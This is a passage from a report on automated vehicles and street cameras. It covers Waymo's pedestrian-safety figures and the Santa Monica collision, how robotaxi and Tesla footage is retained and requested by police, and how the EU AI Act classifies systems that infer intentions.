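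### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The best evidence about automated cars in service comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles (355 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts six crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, 93% fewer than the 81 it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

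Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The count includes minor injuries and, as Waymo (2026) stresses, crashes regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and the distance driven in the same areas, excluding motorways. It then raises the number of human crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

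The adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain because it is a national average and reporting may differ between cities. Even without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 55 instead of 81, and Waymo's six would still be 89% lower. Six is also a small count that could easily have been higher or lower by chance. The usual statistical range for such a count is about 2 to 13, which would mean 84% to 97% fewer crashes if the figure of 81 is right.

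More recent figures are similar. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported an update from Waymo covering 271 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes of all kinds than expected. Waymo puts the reduction for pedestrians at 93%, or 87 fewer crashes, which implies six or seven crashes where human drivers would have had about 94.

### Objections to the comparison

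According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on unmapped roads or in cities with different traffic. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust the figures for the time of day, although crash rates are usually higher late at night. This makes its taxis look worse than they are if they do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and better if they do less of it then.

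Another objection is that average human driving is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this criticism in its headline. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on present road safety, and that nobody has good data on how far unimpaired drivers travel. These are good reasons to use the average when estimating how many injuries the cars prevent, but they do not show that the cars are as safe around pedestrians as a careful driver, or as safe as they could be.

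Waymo publishes these figures about itself, so independent research matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

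IIHS found that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable, a decision that involves judgement. IIHS says the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. The institute's overall figures support the claim that these cars crash less, but they do not independently confirm the 93% reduction for pedestrians.

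Crash counts also measure the whole car, including its sensors, speed and choice of route. A low crash rate could come from accurate predictions about pedestrians, or from driving slowly enough that wrong predictions rarely matter. The difference is unimportant for a pedestrian's safety, but it means that the crash rate cannot show how well the software predicts.

Six crashes are too few to show whether the car protects children and adults equally, or wheelchair users and people who walk. The age gap in research detectors might be much smaller in Waymo's cars, which also have lidar and radar, or it might persist while the total number of injuries stays low. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the cars detected each group late, including in encounters that ended safely.

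### The collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. At about 8.30 in the morning, five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 27 km/h. It braked but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

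This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March. By then, investigators had used video to establish the sequence of events but had not determined the probable cause. NHTSA had opened its own preliminary evaluation on 28 January. The collision happened in the area and period covered by Waymo's figures to March, so it is probably one of the six.

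Herzberg was within range of the Tempe car's sensors for more than five seconds, but the girl may have been visible for much less. A child running at 3 m/s covers the last 1.5 metres to a car's path in half a second, which is as much video as the usual crossing predictors need to make a prediction. The car began to brake before it hit her, so it had detected her by then. The NTSB's preliminary account does not include when the car detected her or whether its sensors could have detected her as she got out.

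If the child was hidden until the last moment, the car could not have predicted her movement from her posture or gaze. It could still have slowed down in response to its surroundings, because a school, the morning drop-off and a queue of cars all make it more likely that a child will run out. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard needs about 8 metres to stop from 27 km/h, but less than 4 metres from 16 km/h.

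The Waymo car was driving below the local speed limit of 40 km/h, but a 24 km/h zone ended only about 12 metres before the place where it hit the girl. Staying below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the car was not going too fast. The NTSB will need to compare its speed with that of a careful human driver who could see the same queue outside the school.

American school-bus laws protect children even when nobody can predict what they will do. When a bus stops and extends its stop sign, drivers generally have to stop whether or not they can see a child. Waymo's cars have had trouble following this rule too, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 of them, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports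 that the inquiry will examine whether a 2025 software recall fixed the problem. A failure to stop for a bus would remove the protection the law gives children, though it would not show that the software mispredicts what they will do.

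## Street footage recorded by self-driving cars

To avoid hitting pedestrians, a self-driving car has to film everyone near the road, including the many people who never step in front of it. The car needs these images for only a few seconds, but the company may want to keep them much longer to train its software. While the company has them, police can ask for them.

### What a robotaxi records

Waymo's cars have up to 29 cameras, which together cover every direction and work in low light, as Neuman reported in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). They also have lidar, radar and outside microphones to detect sirens. Waymo says it does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify people, according to Fox News' *Thief uses Waymo as a getaway car*.

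The images are no longer useful for driving once the car has passed. But training requires stored video, because engineers replay old recordings to check whether new software would have made the right prediction. They especially need recordings of rare situations, such as a child running out between two cars.

Waymo (2026) tells people in Europe in its privacy policy that it uses information from its vehicles' cameras to make maps, to test and improve its cars, and to "develop and promote new products and services". The last purpose goes well beyond preventing crashes. Waymo does not distinguish here between cameras inside the car and those outside.

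### How long Waymo keeps video

Waymo publishes no fixed retention period. It promises to keep personal information no longer than is reasonably necessary for its purposes, but one of those purposes is improving its products. A company can always improve its products, so the promise sets no practical limit.

A burglary in San Francisco gives some idea of how long Waymo keeps video from inside its cars. At about 4 a.m. on 9 January 2026, someone took clothes from a yoga studio and left in the Waymo car that had brought him. Police did not file a warrant until April. By then Waymo had deleted the interior video, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026), so it had kept that video for less than four months. The outside footage showed only blurred faces. The account and credit card used for the booking also gave police no useful leads, as Maxwell reported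 in *Suspected Thief Flees Scene In Waymo With Stolen Goods* (2026).

It is unclear when Waymo blurs the faces. If it blurs them before storing the video, nobody can recover them later, even under a court order, but its own staff can still see them if the blurring happens only when a clip is released. According to the European section of the privacy policy, data from testing and improving the service may include faces and licence plates, which suggests that Waymo stores at least some footage unblurred.

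### Police requests

In December 2021, San Francisco police were investigating the murder of Ahmed Yusufi, an Uber driver. Surveillance video showed several Waymo cars passing around the time of the shooting, and a sergeant drafted a search warrant for hours of their footage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Self-Driving Car Footage Gives Police Controversial New Tool* (2023). A judge quickly approved it, and Waymo supplied the video. A jury convicted Clifford Stokes of the murder in February 2023, Carscoops reported, but it is unclear how much the footage contributed.

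The Star's *Eyes everywhere* (2023) reports that by mid-2023, courts in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona, had issued nine known warrants for footage from Waymo and one for footage from its rival Cruise, and that there may have been more under seal. The crimes under investigation included hit-and-runs, burglaries and aggravated assaults, according to court documents quoted in Schneier's *Self-Driving Cars Are Surveillance Cameras on Wheels*. A San Francisco police training document also said that self-driving cars could be a useful source of video, according to IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage*.

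Police can ask a self-driving car company to search its whole fleet's records for footage without knowing whether any of its cars were nearby. In Chandler, Arizona, a detective investigating a collision obtained a warrant asking Waymo to search its database for any cars in the area at the time and preserve their video. A police spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that one of the cars had filmed a vehicle matching the suspect's.

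Los Angeles police published a Waymo clip on YouTube to ask for help finding a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. The clip was labeled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Police had obtained a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are Newest Mass Surveillance Tool*. Publishing a clip may help find a driver, but it also lets the public see anyone else in the footage without a warrant.

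### What Waymo refuses

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage that lack a valid legal process, such as a warrant or court order (quoted in Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*). In November 2026, she repeated that Waymo considers only formal requests, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*.

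This commitment is useful but weaker than a promise to require a warrant. To get a search warrant, American police must convince a judge that there is probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Some other court orders have a lower standard. Waymo's privacy policy is broader still, because it allows the company to disclose personal information to comply with a "governmental request" or to protect the safety or property of Waymo, its customers or others.

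Waymo also contacts the police on its own initiative. In July 2026 it disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and reported two 15-year-old passengers, who police say were drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from the car. Police said Waymo's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response. Officers had received a report of a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle, so they made a high-risk stop. The teenagers were passengers with an account, not bystanders, but the case resembles the false gun alarm at Kenwood High School, where officers also arrived expecting a real weapon.

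Nobody outside Waymo can check how often it resists requests for footage. The company does not disclose how often it shares footage or in what circumstances, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. Google, whose parent company also owns Waymo, reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of them. Neuman notes that these totals cover all of Google's platforms, including Waymo, so they don't show how many requests involved street footage. The nine warrants found in 2023 remain the best public count, but they cover only two places at a time when the fleet was much smaller.

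### Tesla's cameras and employees

Tesla sells most of its cars to private owners, so their cameras film many more streets and driveways than a taxi fleet does. Reuters reported in April 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had shared recordings from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. Former employees said the recordings included one of a naked man approaching a car and another of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla had assured customers that recordings remained anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used could show where a recording had been made.

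Some of these employees had access because they labelled images to teach Tesla's software to recognise pedestrians and other objects. Training often depends on such labels, so keeping footage for training usually means people will look at it. A rule against police access would not have prevented employees from sharing the images, but Tesla could have limited the sharing by blurring the images, hiding their locations and recording who opened each clip.

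The Dutch data protection authority investigated a different use of the cameras, Sentry Mode, which guards a parked car against theft and vandalism. Cars in this mode had been filming everyone who came near and saving an hour of footage at a time. In February 2023 the authority announced that Tesla had changed the settings. Cars would start recording when someone touched them, rather than at any suspicious movement nearby, and would by default save only the last ten minutes. The headlights would flash to warn passers-by. The authority did not fine Tesla, because it considered the owners legally responsible for what their cars filmed.

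These changes show that a company can record far fewer people without giving up the feature. But making each owner responsible does little to help a passer-by, who would have to find out who owns the car. The changes also do not affect how the cameras are used while the car is driving.

American police seek footage from parked cars as evidence. In July 2024, officers in Oakland, California, seized a Tesla that had been parked outside a shop during a gunfight, and its footage led to murder charges against two people within a couple of weeks. Oakland police obtained court permission to tow Teslas at least three times that year, according to Daily Journal's *Legal battles in the electric vehicle era*. When police tow a car, its owner temporarily loses the use of it, even if they know nothing about the crime.

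### Whether the software needs faces

Uber, which shares street footage with companies developing autonomous vehicles, does not blur the faces in its training data. It argues that eye contact or a quick turn of the head helps a model infer whether a pedestrian intends to cross, and that keeping the raw images "directly boosts intent-prediction fidelity". Uber cites studies showing that human drivers use these clues. This makes the claim plausible, but testing it would require training the same model on blurred and unblurred faces and comparing the results.

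The PIE data showed that head direction is informative. Blurring a face hides head direction less completely than it hides the eyes, since hair, ears and shoulders may remain visible. For distant pedestrians, blurring may remove little information. An adult's head is roughly an eighth of their height, so a person who is 50 pixels tall in the image has a head about six pixels high, which is too small to show eye contact. Blurring removes much more information about someone standing a few metres away.

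There is some direct evidence of how anonymizing images affects tasks simpler than inferring intentions. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained models on anonymized images, including street scenes, and tested how well they detected people and objects, outlined them and estimated poses. Conventional methods such as blurring reduced performance, especially when applied to whole bodies. Replacing faces with realistic synthetic ones reduced it only minimally.

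This supports keeping visible bodies in training footage, but gives much less reason to keep people's real faces. Predicting whether someone will cross could depend on faces more than detecting them does, because a synthetic face may look in a different direction from the original. But gaze mattered far less than the car's speed in Vinkestijn and You's tests. Uber or an independent researcher could use existing datasets to settle whether real faces matter for prediction, reporting recall separately for children and for people close to the car.

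### The bystander's position

Passengers have an account and have accepted Waymo's terms, but people on the pavement have no contract with the company. Some Waymo cars carry a link to the privacy policy, but a car travelling at 40 km/h covers 11 metres a second, so few people could read the link before the car has passed. Reading it would not amount to consent, just as reading the sign at a shop door does not. In Europe, Waymo relies mainly on legitimate interest as its legal basis for using camera footage for mapping and testing.

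European law gives bystanders the right to see their data, have it deleted and object to its use. Waymo provides forms for people without an account, including one for images from its outside cameras in the UK. Anyone using the UK form has to give a precise place, date and time, and Waymo then sends a blurred clip of about 30 seconds. A bystander who remembers only that a car passed between 8:00 and 8:30 would have to pick from about 60 possible clips, and one who never noticed the car cannot make a request.

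If the blur covers every face, applicants may have to recognise themselves by a coat or a bag. Waymo has good reasons for this, because an unblurred clip would reveal other people, and searching its archive by face would require facial recognition, which it says it does not use. But as a result, bystanders can rarely exercise their rights in practice. Deleting old footage by default would protect them better, because nobody would have to fill in a form.

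The problem will affect more people as Waymo expands. Spain has authorised the company to test 16 cars in Madrid, where it hopes to offer rides in 2027 but still needs permits. Ontario has cleared it to test in Toronto, where it plans to offer rides in 2028, and EconoTimes reports that it will map the streets there first. People in both cities will therefore appear in its footage before they can use the service.

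### Blurring, processing in the car and deletion

Companies can limit the harm to bystanders in several ways, each of which addresses a different risk:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring faces before storage | Staff, police or hackers recognising a face later | Recognition by clothes, gait or place |
| Blurring faces only on release | The recipient recognising a face | Access to the original by staff, or by police with a suitable order |
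| Processing images in the car and storing none | Any later viewing of the images | Wrong predictions while driving, and no video to investigate them |
| Deleting footage after a short time | Requests and leaks that come after deletion | Misuse before then, and copies kept for training |

Blurring faces is the weakest of the four protections when the viewer already knows something about the person. A neighbour can still recognise someone by their coat, dog and usual route.

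Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and Wang (2024), in *Video-to-Text Pedestrian Monitoring (VTPM)*, propose replacing stored video with text. Their system, designed for fixed cameras at junctions, tracks pedestrians and writes a report on their movements, including any crossing against the signal. It detected these violations with 90.2% accuracy. A text report reveals much less about a person's appearance, but once the video is deleted, nobody can check the report for errors. Developers also cannot use text reports to train a car's software to recognise pedestrians by sight, so the reports could replace video for traffic statistics but not for most training.

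Storing no video at all would also make crashes harder to investigate. Investigators relied on video to reconstruct the Santa Monica collision, for example. It would be better to delete most footage quickly and keep short clips of crashes, hard braking and wrong predictions. A car that drives 15 hours a day and saves 20 clips of 30 seconds each would keep ten minutes of video, or about 1% of its driving time. Engineers would also need some uneventful clips, because software trained only on near-misses would predict danger everywhere, but a random sample would be enough.

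### Whether the benefits justify keeping the footage

The strongest defence of the cameras is that a car has to see people to avoid killing them. This justifies live analysis without consent, since the car could not detect pedestrians who opted out, and the people filmed benefit directly. Chris Gilliard, a researcher quoted by Schneier, objects that people should be able to go about their lives without surveillance unless someone suspects them of a crime. His objection is weak when the car discards an image within seconds, but much stronger when the company stores it.

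Safety can also justify storing some footage, because better predictions protect other pedestrians later. Children and wheelchair users have the most to gain, since they rarely appear in existing datasets. But this argument justifies keeping footage only while it improves the software, not storing every hour of every journey or using it to promote new products. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at MIT, warned in his comments to Neuman against the "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data for unspecified future purposes".

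The other defence is that footage helps to solve serious crimes. The murder charges in Oakland are good evidence for this, and it would be hard to tell a victim's family that police should ignore a recording that already exists. These are reasons to let police obtain footage with a warrant, but much weaker reasons for a company to keep footage it would otherwise delete, because the same reasoning would justify recording every street all the time. If lawmakers want such an archive, they should authorise it openly and set its limits, as France did for its Olympic cameras.

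Short retention also doesn't have to prevent serious investigations. Police can ask a company to preserve footage within days of a murder and get a warrant for its release later. In the yoga studio case, they waited about three months. Longer retention might have helped them find the man who stole shorts, but it would have required Waymo to keep three months of video of everyone else who rode in its cars.

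## The EU AI Act's rules on inferring intentions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules on what software may infer about people filmed in the street, while national laws largely decide who may film there and how long they may keep the footage. The Act is unusual in mentioning intentions explicitly. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as AI that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording.

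The EU AI Act's rules on inferring intentions apply to a camera system only if it infers an emotion or intention from biometric data. Such systems are legal in most settings, but they generally count as high-risk and must meet requirements for testing, data and supervision.

### What counts as biometric data

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Data protection law adds that the data must allow or confirm unique identification, the condition over which the French evaluation committee and its critics disagreed. The AI Act leaves that condition out, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the omission as deliberate. On this reading, software that infers emotions from posture or movement uses biometric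 data even if it can't identify anyone, so a pose skeleton would usually count as biometric data.

*Recital 14*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, ties the term "biometric data" to its meaning in data protection law. A supplier could therefore argue, against the European Commission's reading, that a skeleton is not biometric data unless it can single someone out. The Commission's reading is more convincing, because the same recital mentions recognising emotions as a separate use of such data. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

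Clothes and objects do not count as biometric data. The draft guidelines give the examples of software that tracks a person wearing a red scarf and supermarket software that detects a product going into a bag, if it only recognises objects. The supermarket example does not clearly cover Veesion's software, which analyses gestures and postures.

### Visible movements

Recital 18 excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements" from emotion recognition unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Software that counts smiles is therefore emotion recognition only if it also infers an emotion from them, such as happiness.

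The recital is less clear about intentions. All eleven of its examples of "emotions or intentions", such as happiness and amusement, are emotions. Its condition about using gestures to infer something also mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets that condition as covering intentions too, so the rules apply to gestures used to infer them. A supplier could reply that legislators meant only intentions tied to a feeling, such as an angry person's wish to hit someone. The Commission has the better argument, because the article itself includes intentions and a recital cannot remove them.

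### Kicking, loitering and crossing the road

The table applies these definitions to three systems.

| System | Biometric data? | Emotion or intention? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for kicking | Yes, if it analyses posture | No, a kick is a visible movement | Not high-risk |
| Alarm for loitering without a reason | Not if it only times how long someone stays | Only if it judges the person's motive | Depends on the method |
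| Crossing prediction | Yes, if it uses posture or head direction | Disputed | Mostly left to vehicle law |

A European Commission draft lists police systems that would not generally be high-risk, including those that detect running, raised arms or a fighting stance. Systems that detect kicking seem to belong in the same group. But the draft classifies police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" as emotion recognition, because they use physical cues to infer anger. The same posture can fit both the "fighting stance" and "aggressive posture" examples.

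The body cameras in the example also analyse faces and estimate whether someone is likely to start a fight. That prediction is probably the best place to draw the line, but the line is not clear, since police are interested in a fighting stance mainly because a blow may follow. The draft also states that number plate readers and weapon detectors fall outside the biometrics rules, but does not repeat this for unusual movements. The final guidelines should explain the difference. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of privacy software, the Commission intends to adopt them by the end of 2026.

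Until then, whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its supplier describes it. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which includes what the supplier promises in its advertising. A company that sells "aggression detection" is more likely to face the high-risk duties than one that sells the same software as a detector of raised arms.

The rules do not cover a loitering detector that only times how long someone stays, whatever its alarm is called, because it uses no biometric data and infers nothing. A program that studied the person's posture to tell a burglar from someone waiting for a bus would infer an intention and count as high-risk. The cruder program is therefore subject to fewer requirements, even though it may well cause more false suspicion.

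An example in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) supports this reading. In it, cameras in a supermarket or bank detect suspicious customers, for instance to conclude that someone is about to commit a robbery. The Commission discusses these cameras as emotion recognition, which it considers high-risk outside workplaces and schools. Suppliers of theft-detection software could argue that it detects only a hand going into a pocket, but a court might consider that shops buy it to find people who intend to steal.

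Read literally, the definition covers crossing prediction, since researchers call it "intention prediction" and many systems use posture or head direction. A carmaker could reply that the software predicts how a pedestrian will move without inferring a purpose. This fairly describes most systems, but a model trained on PIE's labels, which record whether viewers thought a pedestrian wanted to cross, comes closer to inferring an intention.

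### The nearest prohibitions

The Act bans some uses of AI outright, and three of the bans come close to behaviour analysis. One covers predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. An alarm about a kick does not predict a crime, because the kick is already happening. The ban is closer to applying when a system warns that a man beside a shop door is about to break in, since EU law defines profiling broadly enough to include automated evaluation of someone's behaviour and movements.

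The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. According to the European Commission, this exception applies where there is already a reasonable suspicion about the person. Standing near a door for ten minutes is an objective fact, but it is hardly linked directly to a crime. A supplier that claims to predict burglaries from such behaviour therefore takes a legal risk, which it can avoid by claiming only to measure how long someone stands there.

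Another ban covers inferring emotions at work and in education. Its text does not mention intentions, but the European Commission's guidelines include them, as the law firm Freshfields points out. For example, the Commission classifies software as emotion recognition if it infers from a student's voice or gestures that they are furious and about to become violent. A school could use such software only under the exception for medical or safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop can't use the exception to look for staff who might steal. The gun detector at Kenwood would fall outside the ban because it looks for objects.

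This ban is hard to apply to anti-theft cameras because they film shop staff all day. The ban permits the supermarket example only if the shop ensures that the system does not track employees. The Commission accepts that systems looking for aggressive behaviour in football stadiums and stations will inevitably scan some security staff, provided this does not harm them. A shop could ask for the same tolerance, but it would need to show that nobody uses the alerts to judge its employees.

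The ban on real-time remote biometric identification prohibits police from using live cameras in public places to identify people at a distance, with exceptions such as searching for certain victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban applies only if the software compares people's biometric data with a database, so it does not cover software that analyses a person's pose skeleton without making such a comparison.

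According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, the high-risk rules on identification do not cover a police system that tracks a fleeing suspect across cameras by "clothing colour and body outline". This exclusion makes sense for a chase lasting a few minutes. But police could use the same technique to follow someone from a drug advice centre to their front door, where a waiting officer could find out who they are.

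Most behaviour analysis without identification therefore falls outside all three bans. Recital 44 of the Act, which the 2025 guidelines quote, gives a reason to regret this. It expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of inferring emotions, because people express them differently across cultures and situations. Those differences exist in public spaces as well as at work. Legislators limited the ban on inferring emotions to workplaces and schools because of the imbalance of power there, but a person whom armed police stop after an alarm has even less power than an employee or a student.

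### Duties for high-risk systems

Once the high-risk rules apply, the supplier of such a system will have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. Its training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the places where customers will use it and the people there. For a camera system at Kottbusser Tor, that should mean including footage of people who sleep outdoors or use wheelchairs. The supplier must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the Act does not set a maximum false-positive rate.

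The 2026 amendments should make it easier to find out which people a system misjudges. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets suppliers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Suppliers of high-risk systems already had this permission. The wider permission removes one excuse for not comparing error rates between groups, though it does not oblige anyone to publish those rates.

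Human oversight requires the people in charge to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias and be able to override it. According to the European Commission, a system remains high-risk even if a person checks each alarm. A supplier can still claim an exemption if the software performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files. Police would have a weak argument that picking out scenes for an officer is preparatory if the alarm determines whom the officer looks at. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption.

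Before using a high-risk system, public authorities must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who may suffer harm and how they can complain. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty. The police in Berlin would therefore have to make this assessment if their system were high-risk, but a supermarket with similar software would not.

Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Because of this exception, the duty does little for people in a square watched by police. French shops could not rely on the exception while no law authorises their software. Data protection law, including the right to object, still applies when people have been informed.

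Classifying a system as high-risk does not authorise its use. France would still need its closed list of events, or another national law, before police could use the software.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. These dates now apply:

| Date | What applies |
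|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans described above |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities |

The duties for emotion recognition were originally due in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If a shop installs a high-risk system before December 2027, the duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities using such systems must comply by August 2030 even without a design change. The Berlin trial, due to last until 2028, could therefore finish before the duties apply to it, even if its software turns out to be high-risk.

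The delay gives suppliers time to prepare and avoids having the duties apply before the standards are ready. But it also gives companies an incentive to sell systems before the duties apply. An authority that buys a system now could avoid this problem by writing the future duties into the contract.

### Why cars have their own rules

The Act lists road vehicles separately, in Section B of Annex I. According to the text from Osborne Clarke, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, and they don't include the main duties. Under the 2026 amendments, vehicle law is supposed to incorporate similar requirements "in due course", with no date given. The amendments also moved machinery to Section B.

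The exception covers AI that is high-risk because of its role in vehicle safety. It does not mention AI that is high-risk for another reason, such as inferring intentions from biometric data. If predicting whether pedestrians will cross counted as emotion recognition, someone could argue that the main duties apply to it. Legislators probably did not intend that result, and neither set of Commission guidelines discusses pedestrians in this context.

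Type-approval law, under which authorities approve a vehicle model before its sale, focuses on whether the car avoids a collision. Since July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have emergency braking that reacts to pedestrians and cyclists. For cars, the United Nations rules that set the technical standard require this braking to work for an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The walking man in the earlier braking example moves at that speed. The requirement does not cover the running child, who moves more than twice as fast, or a child who comes out from behind a parked car.

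The EU adopted broader rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. The driving system must detect and respond to other road users, including pedestrians, and the manufacturer must support its safety claims with simulations and physical tests. Neither set of rules requires a minimum recall for predicting who will cross. Testing the car's behaviour makes more sense than testing its predictions separately, because a pedestrian is safe if the car stops, whatever it predicted. But the tests should also include running children, wheelchair users and people with white canes.

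### Illinois and South Korea

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the strictest American laws on biometric data, requires a company to get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint, iris or retina scan, or a scan of someone's hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. This gives a customer scanned by a shop's facial recognition a stronger remedy than most Europeans have. But the law doesn't list posture or gait, and it exempts state and local government, so it probably wouldn't restrict the police or a shop that analysed only pose skeletons.

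South Korea has rules for both surveillance and driving systems. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies as "high-impact" both the analysis of biometric information for criminal investigations or arrests and AI that is important to operating vehicles. Its privacy law has a separate rule for moving cameras, such as those on cars, drones and robots, which lets a company film people in public if it makes the filming obvious, for example with a light, a sound or a sign, and they do not refuse. This rule addresses filming by passing cars more directly than the EU AI Act does, but a pedestrian has only a few seconds to notice the warning and no easy way to refuse.

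### Inspections and spot audits

The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to check compliance by entering business premises, copying records and appointing outside auditors. But its powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those in very large online platforms. National authorities will supervise most surveillance software. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can request the documents the Act requires, which may be the most practical way for an outsider to learn how a system performed in tests.

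Documents do not show whether an operator later uses a system for something else. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a proposal to address this problem by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. A city would run its camera AI behind a firewall controlled by an independent body, the Recorder. Before any result left the system, the operator would have to declare which cameras it came from, what period it covered and what it was for. The Recorder would check this declaration against the rules and enter its decision in a tamper-resistant register, without seeing the content of the result.

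The Recorder could not tell whether a declaration was true. An operator could ask for footage to find a missing child, then use it for another purpose. Fujii therefore wants unannounced audits that compare declarations with what the operator actually released, and penalties for those who lied. He told Zorz that the expected cost of being caught should exceed the benefit of misuse. If *p* is the chance that an audit exposes a lie, *S* the penalty and *B* the benefit, this means

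*pS* > *B*.

If auditors checked one release in 100 and recognised every lie, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the benefit. Such a penalty could deter an officer who risks losing a career by looking up a former partner. It would work less well on a city government that pays its fines with public money, so the penalties should also apply to the officials responsible.

Fujii also acknowledges that someone who bypasses the firewall leaves no record, that the Recorder may become too close to the operators, and that the system would enforce discriminatory rules as written. The system controls where results go but does not check whether they are correct, so an honest declaration on every message at Kenwood would not have stopped the police from handcuffing Taki Allen.

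His test of public acceptance is more useful for the cases in this report. He counts people as accepting surveillance only if they say they accept it, give as their reason that they benefited or were not harmed, and have not changed their routes, speech or participation in assemblies. By this standard, the high approval in the French and Mannheim surveys and the positive opinions in his earlier experiment are not enough to show acceptance. That experiment put 11 cameras on streetlights and notified 2,218 households, but did not measure whether anyone behaved differently. He now proposes anonymous surveys, but these would miss people who already avoid the area unless researchers looked for them elsewhere.

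### Independent tests before deployment

The AI Act lets most suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own products, without an independent test. Suppliers of biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body only if they do not fully apply recognised standards.

An independent test of false alarms would not be expensive. In the earlier example of a city looking for fights, the system could wrongly flag at most one normal clip in 12,500. If a system raises no false alarms in *n* independent normal clips, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Testers would therefore need about 37,500 clips, or 52 hours of footage at five seconds per clip. The footage should come from different days, seasons and cameras, because neighbouring clips are not independent.

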